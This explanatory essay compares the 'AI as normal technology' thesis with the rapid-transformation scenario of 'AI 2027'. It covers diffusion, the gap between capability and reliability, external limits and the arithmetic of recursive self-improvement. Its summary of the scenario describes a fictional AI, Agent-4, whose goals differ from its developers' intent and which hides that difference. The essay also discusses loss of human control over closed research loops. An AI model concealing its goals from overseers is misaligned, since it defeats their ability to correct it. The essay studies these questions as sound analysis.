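# Testing "AI as normal technology" against rapid transformative AI, and why the debate stalls

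## What do the two theses claim, and who holds them?

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree widely about how fast it will change the economy and everyday life. Some hold the normal-technology thesis that AI will spread like electricity and the internet, with deep effects that take decades to arrive and people in control throughout. Others hold the rapid-transformation thesis that AI will soon take over the work of improving AI, get better very fast as a result, and transform the world within years. Two long statements, one of each view, were published twelve days apart in April 2025, and much of the later argument has been about them.

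### Two publications in one month

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published online on 3 April, is a fictional month-by-month account of the next few years, with the stated goal of predictive accuracy. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, had worked on governance at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, where he wrote internal reports on how a race towards human-level AI might unfold. According to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), he left in 2024 over concerns that the company was acting recklessly, then teamed up with Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Thomas Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, which advises policymakers, and Romeo Dean was studying computer science at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the material to make it readable, and in *Introducing AI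 2027* he disclaims any credit for the forecast itself. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people.

Kokotajlo also had a record as a forecaster. A scenario he wrote in August 2021, before ChatGPT existed, anticipated models that reason step by step in text, sweeping export controls on AI chips, and training runs costing $100 million.

The other text, *AI as Normal Technology*, is an essay of some 15,000 words by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published on 15 April. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, introduces them as a professor and a doctoral candidate in computer science at Princeton. They had already written a book and a newsletter, both called *AI Snake Oil*, and the newsletter dealt mostly with AI's present and near-term effects. Their essay isn't a reply to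 *AI 2027*, though it looks like one. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, explain that a symposium on AI and democratic freedoms fixed the publication date and that the timing was a coincidence. This is partly why the two texts match up so poorly. The essay sets out a worldview and leaves most counterarguments for later, while the scenario puts dates on its predictions.

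Narayanan and Kapoor call the predictions about technology in Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast "eerily accurate", but say its predictions about social effects were generally wrong, even in direction. They say Kokotajlo has conceded this second point. If they are right, someone can predict AI's abilities well and still be wrong about what society does with them.

### The vocabulary

A *capability* is something an AI system can do when asked, such as fixing a bug in a program. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of such tasks with a scoring rule. An *AI agent* is a system that works through a task with many steps on its own, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. *AI 2027* gives the example of an assistant that a user can tell to order a burrito, and that checks with the user before paying.

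*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and daily life, including the changes they must make to use it well. Narayanan and Kapoor place it last in a sequence of stages, and *Lab vs. Life*, an essay in the newsletter Second Thoughts, describes that sequence. Invention produces new methods, such as new ways of training a model. Innovation turns the methods into products, and adoption is the decision of a person or firm to use one. Work processes, organisations, laws and norms then change more slowly. A company can put a new model on millions of phones in a day, even if none of these slower changes has begun.

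The term *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is harder to pin down because people define it differently. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, distinguishes two kinds of definition: AI that resembles human thinking across a range of abilities, and AI that can perform a range of economically valuable tasks. Narayanan agrees that AGI of the economic kind is, in one sense, already here, because today's models have the economic potential, but says that putting them to use will take decades. For their joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the two teams needed a stricter definition. They settled on *strong AGI*, or "humans in the cloud" for short, which they defined as AI that learns, adapts and acts on its own at least as well as top humans at virtually everything, but faster and more cheaply.

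Kokotajlo and colleagues define *superintelligence* as AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the idea incoherent as people usually conceive it, or impossible, depending on the definition.

*Recursive self-improvement* is a loop in which AI builds better AI, which then builds better AI still. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965, Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual activities would also surpass them at designing machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

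Narayanan argues that it is unclear how much AI has to do before the word "recursive" applies to its self-improvement. At one extreme, a language model proposes small changes to its own design, a program tests them automatically, and the company keeps whatever works. Engineers have long had systems roughly like this. At the other extreme, AI replaces the creativity of all the world's AI researchers, who number in the hundreds of thousands. A company that announces recursive self-improvement could mean either. In a note of September 2026, Narayanan also listed the steps that people tend to conflate: handing a task to AI, automating the task, automating a whole process, making progress faster, recursive self-improvement, and an intelligence explosion. Narayanan thinks that none of these amounts to the next. Kokotajlo and colleagues think that, in AI research at least, the early steps lead to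 the later ones.

### The scenario in *AI 2027*

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which builds a series of AI agents designed above all to speed up AI research. In early 2026 Agent-1 makes the company's progress on algorithms 50 per cent faster. Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027. By March OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of an AI that codes better than its best engineers. By June most of the human staff can no longer contribute, and the rest wake each morning to find another week's worth of progress. Agent-4, which arrives in September, is better at AI research than any human, but its goals differ from the ones OpenBrain intended, and it hides the difference. In October a whistleblower leaks a memo on the problem, the US government steps in, and the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, superintelligence arrives in December 2027. The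 team wrote the "slowdown" ending afterwards, as its best guess at how humans might stay in control from the same starting point.

The team considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians (the dates by which they gave even odds) were later. Readers often took 2027 for the date the team expected. For strong AGI, Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's were 2031. By the time of the joint statement, their medians had moved to 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively. Their forecasts have since moved earlier again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect an AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately and substantially slow down.

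In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that specific stories are less likely to be true than vague ones but more useful to think with, even when each detail is improbable. So if an event in the scenario misses its predicted month, that counts for little against the rapid-transformation thesis. It would count for more if the research loop failed, or if transformation took decades even though the loop worked.

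### What "normal" means

Narayanan and Kapoor present "AI is normal technology" as three statements in one.

The descriptive part of the "AI as normal technology" thesis is that current AI systems are tools, and that thinking of them as humanlike minds is inaccurate and doesn't help much in understanding their effects on society.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI's transformative economic and social effects will take decades. They expect people and organisations to keep control of AI, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling it. They present this as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

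Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people should treat AI as a tool they can and should remain in control of. They recommend that governments reduce uncertainty and build resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks and adapt to them. They warn that drastic measures against a superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

It is possible to accept one part of the normal-technology thesis, whether its description, prediction or prescription, without accepting the others. Kokotajlo and colleagues broadly accept the description, agreeing that AI is a normal technology until it gets close to strong AGI. The prescription cannot be true or false in the way a forecast can. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their thesis is as much a prescription as a prediction, and that human choices could still bring about very different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*.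 *Lab vs. Life*, which both of them reviewed in draft, reduces the essay to one prediction and one choice. The prediction is that there is no fast path to AI so general and intelligent that it breaks the pattern of past technologies. The choice is that people will not take themselves out of the loop. Evidence about AI can help test the prediction, but it is much less useful for judging whether the choice is a good one.

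It is also somewhat unclear how strong the thesis is meant to be. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor describe its core as a causal picture in which a long chain runs from better AI to social effects. Benefits and harms come when people deploy AI rather than when a laboratory develops it, so society has many chances to steer. They call this a very weak claim, almost a tautology to those who share it. But the "decades" timescale and the view that superintelligence is incoherent are stronger claims, and a reader could accept the causal picture while rejecting both. By July 2026 Narayanan was adding the condition that the framework holds unless and until some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes future effects unlike past ones.

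The word "normal" also misleads people about how large an effect the thesis expects. Electricity and the internet count as normal technologies, and electricity changed nearly everything. Narayanan puts AI on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and he and Kapoor believe their expectations for its effect on labour are at the aggressive end of what economists expect. They think AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, much as machines took over most physical ones. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025 and interest in the essay surged, Narayanan and Kapoor told the new converts that they might have misunderstood it, since it predicts slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly.

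Both sides take AI seriously and compare its impact to that of the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo and colleagues open *AI 2027* by predicting that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade will exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. Much of the disagreement is about whether change on that scale can happen in ten years.

### Where the theses conflict

| Question | Narayanan and Kapoor | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
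|---|---|---|
| How long until AI transforms the economy and society? | Decades | Probably within a decade, and possibly within a few years |
| What limits progress? | Mostly things outside the laboratory: feedback from real use, reliability, regulation, the pace at which organisations change | Mostly things inside it: research labour, which AI can supply, and computing power for experiments |
| What follows if AI automates AI research? | Perhaps better AI, but no superintelligence, because the outside limits remain | A sharp acceleration, then superintelligence; nine months after the first superhuman coder in the scenario, though up to five times slower or faster is plausible |
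| Will people still outperform AI in many jobs decades from now? | Yes, for at least the next 50 years | No, once strong AGI exists |

The 50-year figure, from the joint statement in Asterisk, is the boldest entry in the table. Nobody will be able to confirm it for most of that period, but the arrival of strong AGI could refute it at any time.

Kokotajlo and colleagues' thesis depends on AI greatly speeding up AI research, because without that speed-up, their own account of AI before strong AGI is fairly gradual. Narayanan and Kapoor say their thesis would hold even if AI improved itself, because the limits they emphasize are outside AI research. But they concede that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that recursive self-improvement would make this more likely.

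### Who else holds these views

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, attributes the rapid-transformation view to many people in AI, AI safety, and the rationalist and effective altruist communities. He breaks it into three claims: that recursive self-improvement, superintelligence and transformation are each imminent. On the other side, Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is sceptical of recursive self-improvement. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly presents the normal-technology argument as a welcome way to see through the hype. Ethan Zuckerman, writing in Prospect, is deeply sympathetic to the argument but worries about the word "normal".

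Many people hold views between these positions or outside them. Williams points out that each of the three claims combines a view about where AI is heading with a view about speed and scale, so a reader can accept the direction and doubt the speed and scale. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, has come to doubt that the explosion is the right thing to argue about.

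Narayanan and Kapoor regard the two theses as coherent worldviews with different causal stories, and warn that mixing them risks producing an inconsistent hodgepodge. The risk is real, but at least one mixture seems consistent. AI could come to do most AI research and improve quickly while hospitals, courts and factories still take decades to reorganise around it. Narayanan came close to this view in his July 2026 keynote. He allowed that a company could achieve recursive self-improvement in the laboratory, perhaps within a year, but denied that this would suddenly put everyone out of work.

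## Why does the normal-technology thesis expect change over decades?

"AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI is slowed at every stage between new methods and a changed economy. It argues that most of the delay comes after the laboratory work, and that the last stage, in which firms, laws and institutions reorganise, takes longest.

### From a new method to a reorganised economy

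Narayanan and Kapoor adapted the chain from diffusion-of-innovations theory, older research on how new technologies spread. In slides for a World Bank talk on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan illustrated the chain with software development and gave each stage its own measure and "speed limits".

| Stage | Example from software | How to measure progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
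| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Herding around popular ideas |
| Products | AI code editors | Uplift studies, which test how much a product helps professionals in realistic work | The last stretch of product development; unreliable performance |
| Early adoption | Individuals building simple apps with AI | Surveys of use | Learning curves; safety |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person or team | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

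Herding is the tendency of researchers to concentrate on whatever already works. For example, AI researchers sidelined neural networks, the basis of today's systems, for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas are less likely to catch on in fields that publish more papers. So AI may be progressing more slowly than the number of papers suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis depends least on this speed limit, though, because it allows for rapid progress in methods.

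For products, "AI as Normal Technology" uses the self-driving car as its main case and compares it with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and surpassed every human player within hours. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets a car drive in harder conditions, the driving yields better data, and the data improves the software. But that loop took more than two decades because a crash, unlike a lost game of chess, can kill someone, so developers could expand road testing only somewhat with each round.

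Most office work is far less dangerous than driving, but Narayanan and Kapoor think it has a milder version of the same problem. Much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit, meaning nobody has written it down. An AI system has to learn it through use, perhaps separately in each sector or even each company, and privacy rules may stop developers from pooling what it learns.

Once a product works, people still have to learn how to use it. Many programmers began with "vibe coding", describing a program to an AI and accepting whatever it produced. According to *What will be left for us to work on?*, they have since learned that this is a poor way to build software that others depend on, and have moved to more careful methods. People can also be slow to use tools they already have. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, less than 1 per cent of ChatGPT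 users used them on a given day.

Electrification is the standard example of slow adaptation. A steam-powered factory had one enormous engine, with gears and belts carrying its power around the building. When electricity arrived, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric power source and gained little. The economic historian Paul David found that electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for nearly 40 years after Edison opened the first central power station. The gains came when owners realised that they could send electricity wherever they needed it, and rearranged the whole factory around the production line. They also had to hire and train people differently and give workers more autonomy. Nobody could work all this out in advance, so firms in many industries had to experiment.

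Sometimes an institution doesn't adapt at all. Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology even though the downsides of the delay are obvious.

Steam power supports the comparison between electrification and AI, because its gains were also slow to arrive. According to the IMF (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that they came only after 1830, partly because the industries that used steam were at first too small a share of the economy to move the total. The economist Paul Krugman, however, calls electrification a good example but thinks other episodes deserve equal weight. These include the productivity boom after the Second World War, which happened without any radical new technology, and the boom from information technology, which faded disappointingly early. In these episodes, the link between technology and growth looks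 looser than the history of factory electrification alone would suggest.

The estimate of "decades" is therefore a judgement based on a few precedents, and nobody has a good way to calculate it. The field still has no model with validated parameters that connects what AI can do to how far society changes, a gap that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) identifies. The same gap affects predictions of a transformation within years.

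### Capability and reliability

An AI agent that succeeds on 70 per cent of the tasks in a test might handle seven tasks out of ten perfectly every time, or it might fail unpredictably at any task three times in ten. A company could give the first agent those seven tasks and keep the rest for people, but it could hardly let the second do important work unsupervised. Narayanan reports that none of the agent benchmarks the Princeton team examined could measure this difference.

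Narayanan and Kapoor call the general problem the *capability-reliability gap*. Capability is what a system can do, and reliability is how far people can count on it. To measure reliability, Narayanan's team grouped ten to twelve metrics under four headings:

- *Consistency* is whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task.
- *Robustness* is whether it still succeeds when its surroundings change slightly.
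- *Calibration* is whether it can tell, looking back, that it has failed.
- *Operational safety* is whether people can recover from its failures. A badly worded email is recoverable, and a deleted customer database may not be.

The team ran models from three leading companies, released over roughly two years up to mid-2026, on two benchmarks. Accuracy rose sharply in that time, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan concluded that for now an agent can have any two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work, and running without a person. The finding covers one period and two benchmarks, and Narayanan hopes reliability will keep improving. If it caught up with accuracy, one of the main obstacles to full automation would weaken, although the legal and organisational ones would remain.

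The gap between capability and reliability also affects how much work it takes to use AI. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) models a firm in which capability determines which tasks AI can take on, and reliability determines how much checking and rework each task needs. If capability improves faster than reliability, the firm can hand many more tasks to AI, but its staff may then be busy checking them.

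In high-stakes work, checking is slower and a missed error does more harm. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is a tool from Epic, a maker of medical-record software, that was supposed to warn hospitals early about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) suggests one explanation. When researchers gave the model only data from before a patient had received any treatment or medical test, it did no better than a coin toss. It had apparently been relying on signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis, so its warnings came too late to be much use. The failure shows why hospitals want to see a system work on their own wards before they rely on it. It isn't evidence about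 how well today's general-purpose models would diagnose sepsis, because Epic's tool is older and much narrower.

### What a test score leaves out

Epic's internal tests had poor *construct validity*, meaning that they did not measure what people thought they measured. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same is true of many benchmarks. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent of test-takers on the American bar exam. The exam tests knowledge of the law, which language models are good at retrieving, much more than a lawyer's practical skills, which are hard to test in a standard format.

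"AI as Normal Technology" suggests that the tasks that are easiest to score may also be the least important parts of a job. Sorting legal requests by area of law is easy to score because each request has a right answer. Preparing a court filing is hard to score because good lawyers disagree about strategy, yet automating filings would change the profession far more. If this pattern holds across jobs, a field that uses benchmarks to guide its work will keep overestimating its effect on them.

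Forecasts can have the same problem. Forecasters on the site Metaculus gave AI a 95 per cent chance of reaching "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. The question defined parity by performance on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this definition so watered down that the forecast is little guide to whether AI will replace anyone at work.

Proponents of the thesis often cite radiology as a job that has continued despite a prediction that AI would make it obsolete. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously do better within five years. Narayanan concedes in his slides that nobody has identified an ability in which radiologists beat AI, yet projections show the number of radiologists growing for decades.

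If a test has poor construct validity, an employer can infer little from a high score, either that the system can do the job or that it can't. Narayanan and Kapoor propose building the product and trying it with professionals in realistic conditions. When they wrote in 2025, such studies had mostly found modest benefits, with AI helping people more than replacing them. Those findings could change as the models change, but the argument about benchmarks would still be sound.

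### People with tools

Narayanan and Kapoor think power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, matters more than intelligence. They don't think anyone can measure intelligence across species on one scale, so they reject the ladder of intelligence used in many predictions about superintelligence, which puts mice below humans and a future AI far above them. People today have vastly more power than their distant ancestors, with almost the same brains, thanks to accumulated knowledge, tools and institutions.

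"AI as Normal Technology" argues that human ability has no fixed biological limit for AI to surpass. AI is one more tool, so better AI also makes people more able. The relevant comparison is between an AI system working alone and a person working with AI.

Chess is one exception. It rewards rapid calculation and people are slow, so a person teamed with a computer can hardly do better than play whatever the computer suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks are like this. They believe that in many others, chance limits how well anyone can do, much as chaos limits weather forecasts, and that people are already close to that limit. They commit to two examples, forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interests.

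Even someone who accepts all of this might worry about how many AI systems there could be. *Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility that an AI system no cleverer than a very good engineer could still transform an industry if a company could make a million copies of it, each with the same skills and judgement. Whether people using AI would keep up with the copies would then depend less on how clever either group was than on whether the copies needed people to direct them.

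Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more of their working time controlling AI, much as running machines came to dominate factory work. This control includes deciding what the AI should do, checking the result and taking responsibility for it. Deciding what the AI should do is harder than it sounds, as anyone who has commissioned software from an outside firm knows. Narayanan compares the future office worker to a crane operator, who decides where the load goes while the machine does the lifting.

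Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to exercise this kind of control through audits, live monitoring, automatic cut-offs, and giving each system access only to what its task requires. It rarely means having a person approve every action. They say that with such a requirement, either the person approves actions without really checking them, or the system loses out to a less safe competitor.

Software engineering shows what this could mean for productivity. Narayanan divides the work into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that somebody understands and will take responsibility for. Writing and debugging was perhaps a third of the work before AI. If AI made that third instantaneous and changed nothing else, a project would still take two thirds as long as before, so the team would be only 1.5 times as fast. Narayanan thinks the other two parts are, if anything,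 growing. However, the calculation assumes that people keep doing those parts. An AI that could also talk to customers and take over maintenance would allow a larger speedup.

### Limits outside the laboratory

Recursive self-improvement mainly affects methods, the start of the chain. According to the *external-limits argument*, many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so a system cannot remove them by redesigning itself.

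The clearest case is medicine, where Narayanan notes that the hard part of developing a treatment is the clinical trials, which often need thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. Learning anything by experimenting on people or organisations, including in economic policy, is similarly slow because societies won't let experimenters proceed as fast as they like, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't think societies should.

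The need for real-world data is another external limit, since an AI system cannot work out a hospital's unwritten routines from first principles. A third is that regulations in many fields forbid productive uses of today's AI, often for good reasons, and someone will have to amend them. Trust also takes time to build, because organisations usually want to see a system do well at minor tasks before they let it make important decisions.

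Some of these limits are firmer than others. A trial of a drug for a disease that progresses slowly takes years no matter who designed the drug, although a better designer might waste fewer trials on drugs that fail. Regulations last only as long as governments want them to. In pure software or mathematics, a computer can often check a result in minutes, so there is much less to wait for outside the laboratory. The argument is therefore strong against the idea that self-improving AI would transform everything at once, but weaker against the idea that some important fields would change very fast while medicine and government lagged behind.

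Narayanan adds that people would remain a bottleneck even after AI had taken over every task that anyone could clearly specify, because they would still do the essential but hard-to-formalise work that falls between tasks. Narayanan welcomes this because it gives people regular points at which to oversee the process. But Narayanan thinks people could lose that control in a fully closed loop, where AI builds its successors with nobody involved, and Narayanan would regulate such a loop directly.

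### The separate argument about safety

The economic argument doesn't show that AI is safe, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that readers can accept it without their safety argument, or the reverse. In a May 2026 follow-up to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI before causing harm. Their case on misuse depends on whether a new capability helps defenders more than attackers, and on whether societies invest in resilience. They also address the danger of AI acting against its makers' intentions, arguing that people can control AI systems without first perfecting the systems' goals. The writer Derek Thompson accepts the economic argument but rejects the one about safety. He argues that AI's unforeseen abilities in areas such as hacking and biology justify extraordinary government action.

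### Competition, and AI that fits itself in

A cautious firm can take decades to reorganise only if faster rivals don't displace it first. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that start-ups, firms in lightly regulated countries, or companies that ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, could adopt AI early and drive slower firms out of business. Start-ups also have no existing operations to reorganise.

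Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies that cut corners on safety often lose to more careful competitors. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was careful and came out ahead. Cruise moved more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe safety was part of the reason for these outcomes. They also expect countries to face little pressure to compete by adopting AI carelessly, because most of the resulting accidents would happen at home. Their analysis excludes military AI.

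"AI as Normal Technology" gives social media as a counterexample to its own argument, since companies copied each other's addictive feeds and regulators were slow to act. The paper attributes the difference to the fact that everyone can see who caused a car crash, while researchers still argue about what social media has done. A lot of office work seems closer to social media in this respect. If an insurer's AI wrongly turns down one claim in fifty, it may take years for anybody to notice, and meanwhile the insurer has lower costs than its rivals. I expect competition to weaken the barriers fastest in this kind of work.

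Even there, a company that wants to automate has to get past courts, compliance rules, old computer systems and political opposition. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* criticizes people for dismissing these obstacles with a vague remark about "competitive pressures".

The other objection is to the comparison with electricity. Factories had to reorganise around electric power because a motor could not learn how the factory worked. A sufficiently capable AI might learn how an office works, read its old files, use its outdated software and ask colleagues about the rest, much as a new employee does. The slowest stage of the chain would then take less time, because the AI would adapt to the office.

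Narayanan replies that factory owners also wanted electricity to be a drop-in replacement, and it didn't work. This is a weak answer, because the objection is precisely that AI differs from electricity in this respect. The evidence from software is better. Narayanan reports that by September 2026, AI wrote nearly all the code at many companies and teams. They shipped software moderately faster, but they still needed their engineers and had not clearly made things better for users. Software firms are eager adopters with few regulators to satisfy, so if AI could easily fit itself into existing workplaces, we should have seen it do so there early. However, this evidence covers only about a year, and the systems were improving throughout.

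Narayanan also argues that, whatever AI can do, governments should prevent a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people. He thinks this future would be dystopian even if the systems behaved exactly as intended. If AI does learn to fit itself into any workplace, gradual change over decades will depend largely on governments preventing that future.

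## Why does the rapid-transformation thesis expect change within years?

The rapid-transformation thesis depends on AI taking over enough of AI research that each advance speeds up the next, and on the resulting systems being good at much more than AI research. Most of the technical argument is about the first condition, where economists can at least specify what would have to happen.

### The research loop

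*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research roughly into two jobs. Research engineers write and fix code, keep experiments running and collect data, while research scientists choose which experiments to run and interpret the results. The report came out of a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025, when AI helped most with the engineering. One participant at a leading AI company had used its in-house tools to build about a thousand simulated tasks for training future models, far more than he could have built alone.

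Suppose the next improvement halves the computing power that an AI system needs. The company can then run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, or train a better one, and put them to work on the following improvement. Such an improvement doubles *algorithmic efficiency*, which rises as the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), better algorithms cut the cost of training a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. For most of that time, people did the research, so a company that wanted more research labour had to hire. When AI systems do the research, each improvement gives the company more labour to work on the next one.

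Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI that can design and develop its own successor with no human help. But a company could automate all its research and still see progress slow down if the remaining ideas were hard enough to find, and its progress could also accelerate while people still did part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues make this point against I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion.

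*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) offers a more useful criterion. Each system has to help build a successor that is better at improving AI, so that the successor needs less work for a similar gain or gets a bigger gain from the same resources. Progress can speed up even if improvements take more and more work, as long as the capacity to do the work grows faster than the amount of work required.

### Four ways the loop could go

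Participants in the CSET workshop kept talking past each other because they had different pictures of automation in mind. Toner and colleagues describe four.

In the *explosion* model, AI does a growing share of the research, raising productivity by perhaps 20 per cent at first, then tenfold, then a hundredfold. Some tasks are hard to automate for a while, but faster progress soon makes it possible to automate them too, and people end up doing almost none of the work. In the *fizzle* model, AI also does a growing share of the research, but each round yields too little improvement to drive the next, so capabilities level off fairly early.

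In the *Amdahl's law* model, AI speeds up some tasks, such as writing code and running experiments, but never takes over others, such as devising whole new research programmes or operating data centres. The tasks it can't take over limit how fast research can go. In the *expanding pie* model, researchers hand their old tasks to AI but keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of contribution that AI can't yet make. Research may go very fast, but people remain central to it. Toner and colleagues adapted their diagrams of both models from a post by Kapoor.

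Amdahl's law comes from computer science. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If AI does 80 per cent of a job ten times as fast, that part takes 0.08 of the job's original time, and the untouched part still takes 0.2. The whole job then takes 0.28 of the original time, so it is done about 3.6 times as fast. If AI does 90 per cent of the job, the speed-up can't exceed tenfold, even if AI does its part instantly, because the other tenth takes as long as before. Narayanan uses the same arithmetic to estimate that automating a third of software engineering work makes a team 1.5 times as fast.

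| Share of the work AI does | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Ceiling, however fast AI is |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Raising the share of tasks automated from 80 to 90 per cent doubles the ceiling on possible gains, and raising it from 90 to 99 per cent multiplies the ceiling by ten. Most of the possible gain therefore comes from automating the last few tasks, which are presumably the hardest to automate. In the explosion model the share reaches 100 per cent and the ceiling disappears, whereas in the expanding pie model new human work keeps the share below 100 per cent, although that work may also make further progress possible.

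The same limit can apply to the things AI is improving. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two necessary parts, where AI lowers the cost of only one. That part soon costs almost nothing, the other accounts for nearly all the spending, and progress stalls after what they call a "growth spurt". Some improvements also have a natural maximum. Low-level code that already runs at half of a chip's possible efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

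### When would each improvement arrive sooner than the last?

If AI does all the research, whether progress speeds up or slows down depends largely on the return to research, which economists call *r*. This is the number of times AI efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles.

Assume also that research effort grows in step with efficiency, because a company can run twice as many AI researchers once each needs half the computing power. To double efficiency again, the company needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last doubling took. It now does research twice as fast. So each doubling takes

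2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1.2, the next doubling needs about 1.78 times as much research, which at twice the rate takes about 0.89 times as long. Progress accelerates without any more people or chips. If *r* is 0.8, the next doubling needs about 2.38 times as much research and takes about 1.19 times as long, so progress slows down. At exactly 1, the doublings come at a steady rate.

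Two opposing effects determine *r*. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) sets them out using an equation by the economist Charles Jones, in which the rate of improvement is proportional to *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β), where *L* is the amount of research labour and *A* is efficiency. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers getting in each other's way, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If the number of chips is fixed, *L* grows in proportion to *A*, so the rate of improvement is proportional to *A*^(1+λ−β). Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, and *r* is λ divided by β.

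The exponent λ matters because AI research could soon have an enormous number of researchers. As Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out, two teams can easily do the same work, and a second copy of a discovery is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers help only to the extent that a project divides into different useful tasks that can be done at the same time. The doubling-time formula above leaves out this duplication. Allowing for it leaves the threshold at *r* = 1 but makes the acceleration above it and the slowdown below it gentler.

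I think the starting speed matters at least as much as whether *r* is above 1, so it is a mistake to treat *r* = 1 as the line between the two theses, as people sometimes do. If the first doubling takes a year and *r* is 1.2, progress accelerates, but ten doublings, or a roughly thousandfold gain, still take a little over six years. If automation has already made research so fast that the first doubling takes a month, the same gain takes about six months, or about two years if *r* is only 0.8. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) therefore models the initial speed-up separately from *r* and from the distance to the limits of what software can do.

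In theory, an *r* above 1 eventually makes efficiency infinite, because the doublings shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. In its paper, Forethought doubts that anyone in the field expects this. Each loop includes running experiments and training the next model, which takes time. The growth rate can rise without limit only if that time shrinks towards zero. Once a company can't shorten the loop any further, this kind of growth has to end, though AI might have improved a great deal by then.

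### How strong is the loop?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate *r* by comparing two growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the main inputs to research (staff and computing power for experiments). That puts *r* at about 1, which is the threshold.

This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The tripling is a 2024 estimate for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate of a tenfold gain each year for everything that goes into building a model. That would put *r* at about 2 if research inputs were still only tripling. But inputs have probably been growing faster, which would bring the estimate of *r* back down. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

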